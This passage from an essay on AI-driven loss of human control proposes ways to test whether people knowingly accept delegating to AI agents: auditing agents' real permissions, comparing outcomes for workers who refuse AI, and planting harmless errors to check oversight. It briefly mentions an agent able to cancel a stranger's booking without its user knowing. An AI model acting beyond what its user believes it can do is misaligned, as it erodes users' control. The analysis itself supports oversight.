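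Kulveit and colleagues would answer that these remedies depend on employers needing workers. A strike has little force against a company that can run on AI. Employers may eventually stop needing workers, but at the company He and colleagues studied, the number of people reviewing code grew by half.

### What would show that acceptance was informed

A person can accept a loss of control only if she knows what she is giving up. Researchers could ask users what their agents can do without permission, then compare the answers with the agents' actual access and records. Andrew would probably have said, wrongly, that his agent couldn't cancel a stranger's booking. If most users made mistakes like this, their willingness to delegate would be weak evidence that they accepted the risks.

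What happens to employees who refuse to use AI also matters. Researchers could compare the pay, promotions and dismissals of people who use AI with those of colleagues who do similar work without it. If people lost their jobs for refusing, high adoption wouldn't show that they were happy to give up control. An equivalent test for firms would be to offer competitors a binding rule that requires all of them to keep human approval. Ash and Birch would both sign it after delegating, because each would go from $10 million back to $12 million. If firms turned down such a rule even though they expected it to be enforced, it would be harder to argue that they were reluctant to give up control.

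Ratings would be more informative if people gave them later. Chatbot users could review the advice they followed a month later and say whether they would still follow it. This wouldn't catch false beliefs they still held, so someone would also have to check the facts.

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. A falling override rate, like a rising rate of auto-approval, doesn't show whether people are still checking. An organisation could test this by planting a few harmless errors among the recommendations. If people catch the errors, they probably accept the rest because they agree with them.
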